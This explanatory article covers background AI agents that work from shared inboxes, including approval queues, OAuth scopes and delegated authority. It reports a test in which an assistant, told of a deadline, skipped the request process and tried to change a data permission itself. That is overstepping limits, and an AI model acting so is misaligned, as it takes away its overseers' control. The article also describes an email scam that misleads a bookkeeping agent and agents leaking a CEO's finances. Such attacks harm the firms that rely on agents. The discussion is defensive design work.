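# Background AI agents with shared inboxes: permissions, approval and audit

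## What a background agent is and how it runs

A background agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that starts work in response to an event or on a schedule and acts through other software without a person present. It uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to its input. Software around the model turns some of that text into actions, such as sending an email, moving a file or filling in a payment form. The agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose work it does, and may do so for days or months. Many agents take their work from an inbox, which can usually receive messages from anyone who knows the address.

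An older name for roughly the same thing is "ambient agent", introduced in January 2025 by Harrison Chase, chief executive of LangChain, which makes software for building agents. In *Introducing ambient agents*, Chase (2025) complained that chat makes people open a window and type every time they want something done, and limits them to one conversation at a time. He set two conditions for the alternative: events other than human messages should also be able to start the agent, and several agents should be able to run at once. He tested the idea with an email assistant that had been drafting his replies for about six months. The Next Web still used the term in 2026, in *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate*, for an agent that follows a team's conversations in the messaging service Slack. Companies now more often write "always-on" or "personal" agent.

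### How it differs from a chat assistant

A background agent starts at a set time or when something changes in a service it has access to, whereas a chat assistant waits for someone to type. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe automations, added on 29 September 2026, that start when a connected app registers a change, such as new information in a channel the user wants summarised. An agent can also respond to new activity by checking for it on a schedule. Anthropic's agent, Claude Duet, looks through the user's accounts every few hours. Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* quotes the company as saying that nonstop checking would use up a subscriber's plan limits much faster. A message that arrives just after one check can therefore wait for hours, and the agent then processes it along with everything else that has come in since.

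The number of tasks also differs. In a talk available as Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, Chase observed that a person who chats with an agent usually has one running, or perhaps a few in separate windows. The number of agents responding to events depends on how many events occur, and can reach thousands. Nobody can follow thousands of runs as they happen, so the principal has to control them mostly by setting rules beforehand and reading records afterwards.

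A task's state, the record of its progress, also lasts longer. Someone in a chat window expects an answer within seconds, which limits the assistant to simple operations that use outside software once or twice. When nobody is waiting, as Chase pointed out, the agent can use many more tools and add steps to plan or review its work. It can also stop halfway and wait a day for a reply.

A background agent also works while its user is away. A chat user sees the request and the answer together and can object immediately. But when the owner of a firm gets an agent's question at lunchtime about an email that came at breakfast, the owner has seen neither the email nor the steps the agent took in between. Chase stressed that the user's absence does not make the agent fully autonomous. In his design, the agent notifies the user, asks questions and submits drafts for review, though the user responds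 based on the information the agent includes.

All four features come in degrees, and ordinary chat products have been acquiring them. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) document several such additions. The company's browser extension gained recurring tasks in November 2025. Cowork, its tool for office work, gained scheduled tasks in February 2026, and since July those tasks have run with none of the user's devices online. The same subscription can therefore provide both a chat assistant and a background agent, so it is more accurate to classify individual runs as background or not than to classify whole products.

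### What is on the market

By early December 2026, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had a personal agent in public use or preview. All four agents run in the cloud on virtual machines (simulated computers in a data centre), so they can keep working when the user's devices are switched off.

Meta's agent, Muse, has spread fastest. It launched in the United States in September, and The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) reports millions of downloads there. It reached Britain and Australia in November and Brazil on 3 December, according to Exame's *Muse, IA da Meta que faz compras pelo WhatsApp, chega ao Brasil* (2026). According to Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026), Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and returns to the user when something changes or when it needs approval, for instance before it sends an email or makes a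 purchase. In the meantime it may fill in forms, chase a refund or negotiate for the user, and most of this is free.

OpenAI calls its agents dots. They launched on 29 September for subscribers to some of its more expensive plans, and at the start of December OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, as RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reported. Dots were off by default for companies on the Enterprise plan at launch but are now on by default. A dot researches in the background what its user might need next, and has only read-only tools while it does so. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* relays an example from OpenAI in which a dot found that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice, and sent it once the tester agreed. OpenAI also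 plans to give dots their own email addresses, which would let other people write to them directly.

Claude Duet is the hardest of the four to get. Anthropic opened it on 21 October as a research preview with a waitlist, for US subscribers to its Pro and Max plans. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* reported that invitations go out in waves, and as of early November Anthropic's release notes listed no wider release. Duet sends its user a briefing each morning, works through tasks while the user is away, and gets in touch when one is finished or needs a decision. Anthropic aims it at professionals and small business owners, and its connectors, which are software that links the agent to outside services, suit that audience. NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?* counted more than 6,000 connectors and plugins, including Gmail, the accounting program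 QuickBooks and the payroll service Gusto.

Google had already launched Gemini Spark in May. Android Authority's *Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you* described an agent that keeps running when the phone is locked and the laptop is shut, tracks school emails and deadlines, and checks card statements for forgotten subscriptions. In November, Google renamed it Tasks and made it free in the United States, Canada, Japan, Korea, Australia and India, according to UA.News' *Google opens free access to Tasks AI mode*. A help page from before the change, Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria. It also advised users against scheduling tasks they consider sensitive.

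Unlike these, OpenClaw is open-source software that people install themselves, often on their own computer, where it keeps working as long as the machine is running. No single company decides what it is allowed to access. The software firm Tessl says OpenClaw showed what a model can do with broad access to a user's computer, but also exposed credential leaks and flaws that let outsiders take control of the agent.

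Most of what is publicly known about the commercial agents comes from the companies that sell them. Siegler (2026), a technology columnist, gives a user's account in *Blame My AI Agent*. He ran Muse, dots and Duet on his own email at the same time. Within a few months he had largely stopped checking the inbox himself and relied on the agents' summaries and a list of messages that needed an answer. He still turns down every reply they draft, because he wants to know what goes out in his name, and he finds reviewing the drafts tedious. This is one enthusiast's experience, and he gives no count of messages the agents missed, which would be hard for him to make after he had largely stopped checking.

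### One cycle of work

A hypothetical firm of ten people has handed its routine bookkeeping to a background agent. The agent reads accounts@, an address that customers, suppliers and staff all write to. It can also see the owner's calendar, send mail and prepare payments. These abilities are ordinary. Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365, for example, has been able to send email and manage calendar events since July 2026, if an administrator turns those functions on.

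A message arrives at accounts@ under the name of a supplier that the firm pays every month. The sender writes that the supplier has moved to a new bank and asks the firm to update the account details before the next payment.

When an email arrives, the mail connector passes it on or a scheduled check finds it, and the software that manages the agent starts a run. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. MCP defines a common format for services to list the operations they offer and for agents to request them, so a developer can write a connector once and use it with many agents.

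Next the software assembles what the model will read. In each run, a language model has only its context window, the limited amount of text that it can take in at one time, so it does not remember earlier runs. For the firm's agent, the window will hold the owner's standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the supplier's email, and some entries from agent memory, which is information that the agent stores and brings into later tasks. Since July 2026, Claude's memory has consisted of separate entries sorted by category, which the model reads and updates as it works. LangChain's version is a store of labelled entries that the agent can search by meaning. An entry might record that this supplier's invoices fall due on the fifteenth and that the owner hates late fees. The owner's instructions and the supplier's email both reach the model as text in the same window.

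The model then proposes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details it needs, such as "find supplier" with the supplier's name. The model can only write this request; it cannot open the firm's ledger itself. A separate program decides whether to run the request and, if so, contacts the accounting service and returns the answer. Most of the safeguards in these products operate between the request and its execution.

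The software adds the result to the context window as text, and the model reads the whole window again and proposes its next step. It may search the mailbox for earlier letters from the supplier, then check the calendar and find that the owner is on a flight until two. It might then request a change to the supplier's record and draft a confirmation. One incoming email can lead to dozens of these rounds. If the text outgrows the window, the software has to shorten it. Since November 2025, Claude has done this by summarising the earlier part of a conversation as it nears the limit. An agent on a long task therefore works partly from summaries of what it read and did, and these may omit details that seemed minor at the time.

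The software saves the agent's state between steps, which makes long pauses possible. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, saves it after every action. Suppose the agent is set up to ask before it changes bank details. It sends the owner a question and stops. Nothing needs to run for the six hours until the owner lands and answers. The software then reloads the saved state and resumes the work at the same step. Chase described another use of saved states, which he calls "time travel", in which a person goes back to, say, the tenth of a hundred steps, changes something and lets the agent continue from there. This rewinds the agent's own record but does not recall emails it has already sent.

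A saved state can go out of date while the agent waits. If the real supplier writes in the meantime to say that its email account has been broken into, the agent will not take that message into account unless the software checks the mailbox again before the task resumes.

Saved state belongs to a single task and normally stops mattering when the task ends, whereas a memory entry appears in later tasks. If the agent records the new account number in memory as a fact about the supplier, next month's run will start from that note, and the email it came from may not be in the context window.

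Suppliers do change banks, so the message may be genuine, but it may also come from a thief who has got into the supplier's mailbox and copied the style of its earlier letters. In either case, the agent can look up the supplier, change the record and send its confirmation in the same way. If the firm doesn't require the agent to stop before making the change, the new details will be in the ledger long before the owner's plane lands.

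## Inboxes as the place where agents get work and report back

People use "agent inbox" to mean a shared address like accounts@, one person's mailbox that an agent reads, a mailbox of the agent's own, or a queue where the agent leaves questions for people to answer. These arrangements differ in who can give the agent work, who sees its replies, and whose name is on them.

### Four arrangements with one name

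Personal agents mostly read their user's own mailbox, so anyone who knows the user's address can send them text, usually without knowing that the agent exists. The user sees the drafts, but the agent's emails go out under the user's name and address, so recipients can't easily tell who wrote them. Chase told his readers that his assistant might have drafted the emails they had from him, which some of them presumably hadn't known.

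In late November, Google announced that firms using Google Workspace can require outside agents to get the user's approval before sending Gmail to anyone outside the firm (Mynavi News, *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認*, 2026). The agents can draft emails without approval. Google also plans to add a way to block these agents from particular emails and files.

Customers, suppliers and every colleague can write to the agent in a team's shared mailbox, such as accounts@. Everyone with access to the mailbox can read what the agent sends. The replies carry the firm's name, and a supplier who gets one doesn't know whether the agent or the office manager wrote it. In a team's chat channel, normally only members can post, everyone in the channel sees the answer, and the agent usually posts under its own name.

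Slack Code, which Slack launched in August, lets an agent open a channel for a single task and bring in the colleagues and files it needs. Those colleagues can follow the work, correct the agent and approve its changes. According to Slack, the coding agent GitHub Copilot opens such a channel in 30% of its sessions. That figure may not apply to bookkeeping, since programming teams are used to reviewing one another's work.

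OpenAI's version is looser. Engadget's *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* describes a Space where coworkers, ChatGPT and dots all draw on the same information. People can also mention @ChatGPT in a Slack or Microsoft Teams channel, thread or private message, and which one they choose affects who reads the answer.

An agent can also have its own address, as Google's Gemini agent can. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian (2026), announced it on 8 October in *Gemini at Work 2026*. CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* quotes him as saying that it can serve as a personal assistant, work for a group of people, or fill a role such as analyst in a finance department. For such a role, the company creates what Google calls a coworker agent. This agent gets an email address, a calendar, file storage and an entry in the company directory, according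 to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«غوغل كلاود» تحوّل «جيميناي» من مساعد ذكي إلى «زميل عمل» رقمي*. Jornal do Commercio's *Google Cloud apresenta o Gemini Agent* (2026) gives the address format as @agents.company.com, so an attentive recipient can see that an agent is writing. Colleagues can write to the agent, and so can outsiders who have its address, unless the company's mail system blocks them.

Employees give the coworker agent tasks much as they would a new colleague, by adding it to a group chat or mentioning it in a document. In Google's example, a marketing manager asks an events agent in a group chat to prepare a document on readiness for a product launch. The agent returns the document to the whole group. It can then answer comments and suggest edits under its own name, which also appears in the document's version history. Wprost's *Gemini pracuje jak kolega z zespołu. Google pokazuje agenta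 AI dla firm* points out that the agent's actions are recorded under that name and never under an employee's. The agent's work can therefore be told apart from the manager's, which is hard in a mailbox they share. In October the agent was still in private preview, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals Gemini Agents*, so most of this is Google's description of its own product.

Zoho, a maker of business software, sells agent mailboxes to developers. *AgentInbox for AI email automation* (Foroudian, 2026), a promotional article, describes a service that gives each agent a mailbox, its own credentials and a log. One reason to give agents their own accounts is that when an agent sends a message from a person's account, it is less clear who is accountable for it. The service also extracts verification codes and password-reset links from incoming mail. An agent could therefore use its mailbox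 to open accounts on other services, and anyone who got into the mailbox might be able to take over those accounts.

A review queue carries messages in the other direction, with the agent writing and people in the firm answering. Outsiders can't post there, although a supplier's words may appear in an item if the agent quotes them. Only people with access to the queue see the exchange. Nothing leaves the firm until the software carries out an approved action, which goes out under the connected account's name. LangChain calls its queue "Agent Inbox". Its *UX for Agents, Part 2* concedes that this is really an inbox for people to help agents, and calls that "a bit of a chilling thought".

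Google uses the word in much the same way. In April 2026 it added an Inbox to Gemini Enterprise, its platform for company agents. ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment* described the Inbox as a central dashboard for managing agent activity. Staff also handle approvals and alerts there, according to Google Cloud's *Get ready for the agentic era*. The Gemini agent that Google announced in October also reports its progress in a task inbox, so a single agent can have one inbox for receiving work and another where people follow what it does.

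### How an inbox gives an agent standing

An agent that works from an inbox can acquire standing, a recognised and lasting role in the firm, which a chat assistant does not get from answering a single question. Others can write to the agent's address, its messages can commit the principal, it keeps its access between tasks, and colleagues come to rely on it. An agent may have some of these features without the others.

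The address accounts@ existed before the agent. It appears on the firm's invoices and in its suppliers' records, and people who write to it expect to reach someone who deals with payments. The agent now receives their mail under the same expectation. Whoever sent the email about the supplier's new bank did not need to know that an agent would read it. But an address alone does not amount to a role. Zoho's largest plan allows 5,000 inboxes a day, and the uses Foroudian lists for the service include disposable inboxes for testing software.

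Messages from accounts@ can also commit the firm. If the agent replies to a supplier that it has recorded the new account and that the firm will pay on the fifteenth, the supplier will probably take this as the firm's word and may ship the next order because of it. Whether the reply is legally binding depends on the jurisdiction and on what the firm has led the supplier to expect, but it can have practical consequences well before anyone settles that question. An agent used by Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, booked a restaurant table for an evening when she already had plans. According to Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*, she then had to get the agent to cancel and to ask the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of $50 a head, which it did. An agent that can only draft messages doesn't commit anyone in this way, because a person decides whether to send each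 one.

The agent's connections to the mailbox, the ledger and the payment system stay open between tasks because its credentials work until they expire or someone revokes them. Even when no bills are due, an email to accounts@ can start a run that is able to change a supplier's record. The owner granted that access once, perhaps months earlier, with ordinary invoices in mind.

Firms tend to come to rely on an agent without deciding to. In the first week, the office manager probably reads everything in accounts@ alongside the agent. After three months without a visible error, she may read only its summaries, as Siegler came to do with his own mail. By then, nobody may remember that this supplier always used to phone before changing anything. Suppliers also stop phoning because accounts@ answers within the hour. Switching the agent off would now leave mail unanswered, so the firm has a reason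 to keep it running even after something has gone wrong.

If the firm lets the accounts@ agent send mail by itself, the agent has standing in all these respects. If a person has to send its drafts, colleagues may rely on the agent just as much, but the drafts commit nobody until that person sends them. An agent in the owner's personal mailbox has less standing with outsiders, who believe they are writing to the owner.

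### The review queue step by step

In Chase's design, the agent notifies the user of something it has no power to deal with, such as a contract that needs a signature. It asks a question when it lacks information, such as whether the user wants to go to a conference. It requests a review when an action is risky enough to need a person's agreement, such as sending an email.

A question and a review may look alike in the queue, but they have different triggers. An agent sends a question only when the model detects that it is missing information. A developer can hard-code a review, so that the software holds every action of a certain kind regardless of the model's confidence. If an agent accepts the supplier's email as genuine, it has no reason to send a question, but a rule that holds all changes to bank details still applies.

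The queue works as a state machine, so a run is always in one of a few defined states and only certain events move it to another. The run begins in a working state. When the agent proposes to change the supplier's bank details, the program calls LangGraph's "interrupt" function, saves the run's state and stops, leaving the run waiting for a person.

An item then appears in the queue showing the proposed action, including the supplier's name and new account number, and any context the developer has chosen to show. If that context is only a line from the agent saying that the supplier has changed banks, the owner has little basis for a decision. She can judge the request better if she also sees the original email, the old account number and a note that nobody has telephoned the supplier.

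A person reviewing an agent's proposed action can accept it, edit it, respond with a comment, or ignore it. Chase's article covers the first three options, and LangChain's Agent Inbox software adds the fourth.

| Answer | What the software does | In the accounts@ example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Carries out the action as proposed | The new bank details go into the ledger |
| Edit | Carries out the action with the person's changes | The owner sets the change to start next month |
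| Respond | Passes the comment to the model, which proposes another step | The owner writes "ring them first, on the number we already have", and the agent prepares a task for the office manager |
| Ignore | Drops the action, after which the run ends or continues, depending on the program | The ledger keeps the old details |

When the run resumes, the software applies the owner's answer. If the owner replied with a comment, the model's next proposal may interrupt the run again, so an item can go back and forth several times before the run ends.

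If nobody answers an item, the run keeps waiting, possibly for weeks, whereas choosing to ignore an item is a decision by the owner. Waiting is safe for a change of bank details, because the old details remain in place, but it would be worse for an invoice that carries a late fee. A developer who adds a time limit has to decide what the software should do when the limit passes, and treating silence as consent would defeat the purpose of the review.

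Sometimes the mistake is in an earlier step. The agent may have looked up the wrong supplier at the fourth step of ten and built the later steps on that mistake. LangChain describes several ways for a person to rewind the run and correct such a step. She can write the correct tool call herself, and the run continues as if the model had produced it. She can explain the error and have the model try again. Or she can change the instructions or the saved state and rerun the work from that step, so the model no longer sees its earlier mistake. The company calls this "human-on-the-loop" supervision, in which the person can inspect the steps and intervene without waiting for the agent to ask.

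An answer given in the queue can also affect later items. Chase considers it a benefit that the agent can store people's feedback in memory and learn from it. But if the owner hurriedly writes that there is no need to ask about this supplier, and the agent stores the comment as a general preference, the agent may also apply it to next month's request.

Chase first had his assistant send him questions in Slack, where he found it easy to lose track of notifications. The separate queue shows all open items together. At launch, it sorted them only by time and served a single user, though he planned to add priorities and a way to see who was responsible for each item. A firm with several possible reviewers needs to see who is responsible, because otherwise the owner and the office manager may both see the item about the supplier's bank and each assume that the other has made the phone call.

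### When several people share one agent

An agent that works for one person can treat that person's instructions as final. A shared agent may get reasonable but conflicting instructions from people who all have some claim on its work. Suppose the owner has told the accounts@ agent to pay nothing into a new account until someone has telephoned the supplier. The office manager wants every invoice cleared by Friday, and a salesperson forwards the supplier's email with a note to sort it out today. An email shows the sender's address but not their authority over payments, so the firm has to specify who can set the payment rules, who can make exceptions, and who can only submit requests. Otherwise the agent has to infer this from the messages, and may reach different answers at different times.

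Slack's example of shared work goes more smoothly. An alert arrives at 2 a.m., and an agent starts working on a fix. The engineer on call notices that the agent is looking at the wrong service and redirects it. A colleague who knows the right service adds missing context, and the team lead then has a proposed fix to decide on. Everyone in this example wants the same thing, and Slack doesn't explain what should happen if two engineers redirect the agent in opposite directions.

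The people who share an agent may also have different access rights. If the agent uses the access of whoever asks, it may fetch a file that only the owner can open and post it where all the staff can read it. If it has broad access of its own, a junior employee can ask it for salary figures that he couldn't look up himself. Slack and Google describe narrower designs. An agent in a code channel inherits the channel's permissions, and the coworker agent can use only shared context, as Jornal do Commercio reported. With these limits, the agent can reveal less, but it also has less information to work with.

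Even with the right access, an agent can send an answer to the wrong people. A salesperson might email accounts@, copying in two customers, to ask when the owner can sign a contract. The agent might then check the owner's calendar and reply to everyone that she is at a hospital appointment until two. The salesperson needed only the time, and the customers should not have been told the reason. In a channel, an answer may also reach people who join after the agent posts it. Slack presents it as an advantage that a coworker can step into a task later and see its full history.

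### The Shane Mac case

In October 2026, an employee alerted Shane Mac, chief executive of XMTP Labs, to a message in the company's Slack that gave Mac's checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project, and recurring charges for Netflix and car insurance. Mac used two agents made with SpaceXAI's Grok Bot. One, which he called "Personal CFO", had read-only access to his bank accounts, and the other, "Chief of Staff", had access to his work Slack. Mint reported that he had used a personal agent since August without trouble.

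Mac had meant the finance agent to prepare a monthly summary for him alone, according to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*. The agent posted the summary under his name, and other executives could read it for about two hours.

Accounts of the cause differ. Mint reported that the agent confused chat groups with similar names, and Mac wrote afterwards that it had handled an ambiguous instruction badly. Heute, citing the German technology outlet t3n, reported that the finance agent had no access to Slack but could communicate with the agent that did. According to Heute, because one agent had the title "CFO", the other judged the executives' channel a sensible place to post. Both accounts may be partly right if the report passed between the agents and the second one then chose the wrong group. The bot's own explanation, "Wrong audience for personal cash—period", doesn't help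 much, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action without any record of what caused it.

Neither account involves an attacker. The restriction on the bank connection also worked, since the agent could read the bank accounts but not move money. However, read-only access does not limit where an agent sends what it has read. Mac believed that using two agents kept his personal affairs separate from his work. If the agents could exchange messages, as Heute reported, then together they could read his bank accounts and post to the company's Slack, although neither could do both alone.

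A review step before each Slack post might have caught the mistake if it had shown Mac the channel and its members as well as the text. He disconnected all his personal connectors for the time being. The Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem.

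## Whose authority an agent acts with, and how permissions are granted

Shane Mac's finance agent could read his bank balances because he had connected it to his accounts. Most agents get their access this way, from a person who agrees once on a screen that lists the permissions the software is requesting.

### From the consent screen to the action

Suppose accounts@ is a Gmail address and the firm's owner wants to connect the agent to it. The agent's software sends her browser to Google, where she signs in and sees a list of requested permissions. This procedure follows OAuth, a standard for giving a program access to an account without sharing the password. Each permission corresponds to a scope, a named set of operations the program may carry out. For mail, Google's tutorial on building a Workspace agent uses the scopes gmail.readonly, gmail.compose and gmail.send.

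Scope names are only a rough guide to what each scope permits. The compose scope covers sending as well as writing drafts, so the owner can't restrict the agent to drafts by choosing a scope. She can refuse individual scopes, though. According to *Dealing with partial consent in Google OAuth clients* (2022), Google treats all scopes as optional, and a program has to check which ones it received.

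When she clicks Allow, Google issues an access token, a string of characters that the software sends with its requests. Google's reply, printed in the same article, lists the granted scopes, a lifetime of 3,599 seconds and the token type, "Bearer", which means that anyone who holds the token can use it. No field in the reply records why the user agreed. An hour is too short for an agent that works for months, so the software usually also gets a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the owner again.

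A week later the agent proposes an email to a supplier. Its software passes the message to Gmail with the token. Gmail checks that the token is valid and that its scopes include sending, then sends the email. The same check would pass if the agent were sending the firm's customer list to a thief. The read scope is just as broad, since it lets the agent open every message in the mailbox, including those unrelated to bookkeeping.

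In November 2026 Google explained that it had built its older interfaces "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*. When someone clicks Send in a mail app, the service can reasonably take the app's token as a sign that the person wanted to send the email. A background agent presents the same kind of token even though nobody has clicked Send.

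### Borrowed, shared and separate identities

The simplest design gives the agent its user's identity. For example, an agent that connects through Google's MCP server for Gmail inherits the user's permissions. This settles many questions about access, because the agent can't open anything the user couldn't. But the owner of a firm can open nearly everything, and an agent that handles routine bills needs very little of it. If a service records only the owner's identity, the agent's actions also look like hers.

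People who install OpenClaw or similar software often give it their account credentials. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four such agents. In all four, the code that decides which files the agent may open runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who takes control of the text-processing code may therefore get past the file check.

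A firm can instead run the agent through a shared service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Several agents or other programs may share it. Workato, which makes integration software, describes a similar option in its guide *Gmail MCP server*. The person who builds a Gmail tool can have users connect with their own credentials or let everyone use the builder's connection. In the second case, a trainee's request reaches Gmail with the builder's access.

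Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a customer with a $149 order tells a support agent to refund $10,000. An agent on a shared database connection could authorise the payment, and the database could not identify which program made the request. Google recommends giving each agent its own service account and a key for signing every change, so that the database can verify which agent made it. A signed refund can still be wrong, and Google adds separate limits on the amount.

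In the third design, the agent has its own identity, and a person or firm delegates limited authority to it. Google Cloud announced in April that every agent on its platform could have a unique cryptographic ID, which the platform attaches to each of the agent's actions (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*). An agent with its own identity can have less access than the person it works for. In Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud unpacks governance challenges of AI agents*, Google Cloud's Michael Gerstenhaber gives the example of an agent that may read one secret document for a task but not the top-secret files its manager can see. Similarly, the accounts@ agent could see suppliers' mail but not the owner's calendar.

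That takes more work to set up, because somebody has to decide what each agent may do and update those permissions when its job changes. Some services also recognise only human users. For those, *AI Agent Identity*, an article by ZITADEL, which sells identity software, recommends using the firm's gateway, the software that the agent's requests pass through, to record which agent acted.

### The confused deputy

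An agent with a powerful account can become a confused deputy, a program that people can manipulate into using privileges they don't have themselves. If the supplier's email about its new bank comes from a thief, the thief is trying to get the agent to change the firm's ledger, which the agent has the right to do and the thief does not.

An AI agent can exceed its authority even when no thief is involved. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops business AI products, describes his team's test of an assistant whose job was to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly.

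Vuppala then gives a hypothetical case in which an employee called Emily asks an assistant for view access to a dashboard about a customer, Acme. Her sign-in proves who she is and her message shows what she wants, but neither determines what the assistant may do for her. If the assistant uses a shared administrator account, the analytics application will accept the change as an administrator's, even if Emily has no right to the data. The application's log will record the administrator account, but not her request or anyone's approval.

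In Vuppala's safer version, the assistant can only submit a request. It looks for the dashboard in a catalogue of what Emily is allowed to discover, and asks her to choose if two dashboards match. A policy check confirms that she works on the Acme account. The assistant then shows her exactly what it will submit. When she confirms, the system records the assistant, her account, the dashboard and permission to submit one request for viewing access. This authority expires if the assistant doesn't use it, and the request system accepts it only once. If a connection fault makes the assistant resend the request, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a new request.

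Emily may still write that the dashboard's owner is out and ask the assistant to let her in. The assistant may well try, but its connection to the application can only check permissions. A separate service has the right to change them, and it acts after the designated approver has agreed. That service takes the details from the approved record and ignores anything the assistant sends it. It also checks again that Emily is still on the Acme account and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard.

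Vuppala gives no measurements of how well this works, and it requires more engineering than an administrator account. Its main advantage is that the application blocks the direct change without having to work out why the assistant attempted it, whether because of a deadline, a hidden instruction in a document or the assistant's own reasoning.

### A narrow grant beside a broad one

Two extensions of OAuth can carry a permission like Emily's. With OAuth Token Exchange, the assistant's software sends one token representing Emily and another representing the assistant to the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. If the server's rules permit the combination, it issues a new token that names Emily as the subject and, in a separate field, the assistant as the actor. The application can then allow Emily to do something herself but not allow an assistant to do it for her.

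Token Exchange also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only Emily, so the application can't tell Emily from her agent. ZITADEL advises against impersonation for agents but acknowledges that the standard allows it. A token may also include the ID of the app that requested it, but that ID doesn't identify a particular agent, because thousands of people's agents can run from a single app.

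Rich Authorization Requests can specify what the agent may do in more detail than an ordinary scope, which is a short label such as "edit suppliers". With this extension, the software sends a structured description that can name the type of permission, the actions, the resource and further details. One example in the standard is a payment of a set amount to one named merchant. The accounts@ agent could use the same format to seek permission to propose one change to one supplier's record.

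The table sets out such a grant next to a broad one that would also let the agent do the job.

| Field | Narrow grant | Broad grant |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The accounts@ agent | A service account that the agent shares with other programs |
| For whom | The owner | No person named |
| Resource | One supplier's record | The mailbox, the ledger and the payment system |
| Action | Submit one request to change the bank account | Read, edit, send and prepare payments |
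| Details | The old and new account numbers that the owner saw | Any |
| Number of uses | One | Unlimited |
| Expires | At the end of the day | When someone withdraws it |
| Who makes the change | A separate service, after the office manager has phoned the supplier | The agent |

If the agent misreads another email that afternoon, it can't use the narrow grant to change a different supplier's record. The broad grant would allow that mistake and many others that nobody considered when setting up the agent.

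A firm couldn't run the agent on narrow grants alone, however, because the agent has to read each email before anyone knows what permission the task will need. It therefore needs standing access to the mailbox, which the firm could combine with one-off grants for changing records and moving money. The owner would then have to confirm more requests, and might start confirming them without looking closely.

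The extensions also work only if the service receiving the request supports them. If the accounting program recognizes only "edit suppliers", a detailed description of the one permitted change will have no effect there. As Biometric Update's article points out, the standards also don't specify what a person may delegate, so the firm has to set that rule itself. Even a perfectly enforced grant can contain a thief's account number, because the fields describe what the owner approved and can't show whose account it is.

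### How users can set limits themselves

Most owners of small firms could not write the narrow grant in the table, though an engineer could. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews systems that let each user set different rules. A single rule from the manufacturer can't suit everyone, because one person may want an agent to give passport details only to well-known airlines, another may need it to send them to a small travel agency, and a third may not want it to send them at all.

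The two researchers searched the literature from April to early June 2026. They started with 30 proposals and kept 21, dropping those that covered only standalone language models, applied one policy to all users, or described no concrete system. Eight came from peer-reviewed publications, twelve from preprints, and one from an open-source project without a paper. The researchers compared how users specify a rule, how the system derives an internal version of it, and how it enforces that version when the agent acts.

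The owner's rule is that the agent must pay nothing into a new account until someone has phoned the supplier. Six of the 21 systems would let her type this as a sentence. Five offer a fixed list of choices, like "always", "once" and "never" on a phone. Three use security labels, which mark data as private or public and control where it may go. Two accept flexible rules within a set structure, and one, AgentSpec, accepts anything, including her own program code. Another five give her no way to state a rule and instead predict one from her request or the state of the task. The counts add up to 22 because AC4A accepts both sentences and fixed choices.

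The software then needs a version of the rule it can apply. Nine systems can use exactly what the user specified, two convert it by a fixed procedure, and four use an AI model to translate it. In seven, a model predicts the policy from the task or from earlier decisions. Some systems again fall into more than one group. The owner might never see the translated or predicted rule, and so might not learn that "new account" in it covers only accounts at a different bank.

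Twelve systems enforce permissions with deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same facts. Three of these also ask the user to decide during the task. Other systems have a model judge each action or write the checking code, and both methods are vulnerable to model errors and prompt injection. One system has no enforcement and relies on the agent to comply.

Michael and Roesner examined how many systems combine low effort for the user, formal specification and deterministic enforcement. A formal specification states rules in a precise logical or mathematical form, so that a program can analyse them without guessing what the user meant. Twelve systems keep the user's effort low, eleven use formal specifications and twelve enforce rules deterministically, but none fully achieves all three. Of the twelve low-effort systems, five enforce rules deterministically and two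 others use formal specifications.

Michael and Roesner name two systems as coming closest to combining ease of use, a formal basis and reliable enforcement. AC4A is easy to use, but its formal basis is undeveloped and it relies on outside tools for enforcement. PRUDENTIA has formal rules and reliable enforcement but requires the user to make decisions on every query. They think a system with all three properties is achievable, since others already combine two.

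That may be too optimistic. A sentence is easy to write partly because it can leave out details that a formal rule has to specify. If the owner doesn't say whether correcting a digit in an old account number makes it a new account, she has to answer another question or a model has to guess. If the guess is wrong, deterministic enforcement would apply it every time.

Other gaps in the research matter particularly for an agent that many people can write to. Only GuardAgent considers a malicious user among several users. Six systems clearly let people change or withdraw permissions later, but two of those allow it only between sessions. Several teams analysed their rules or designs mathematically, but none proved that the enforcement code was correct.

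### What the commercial agents did with the settings

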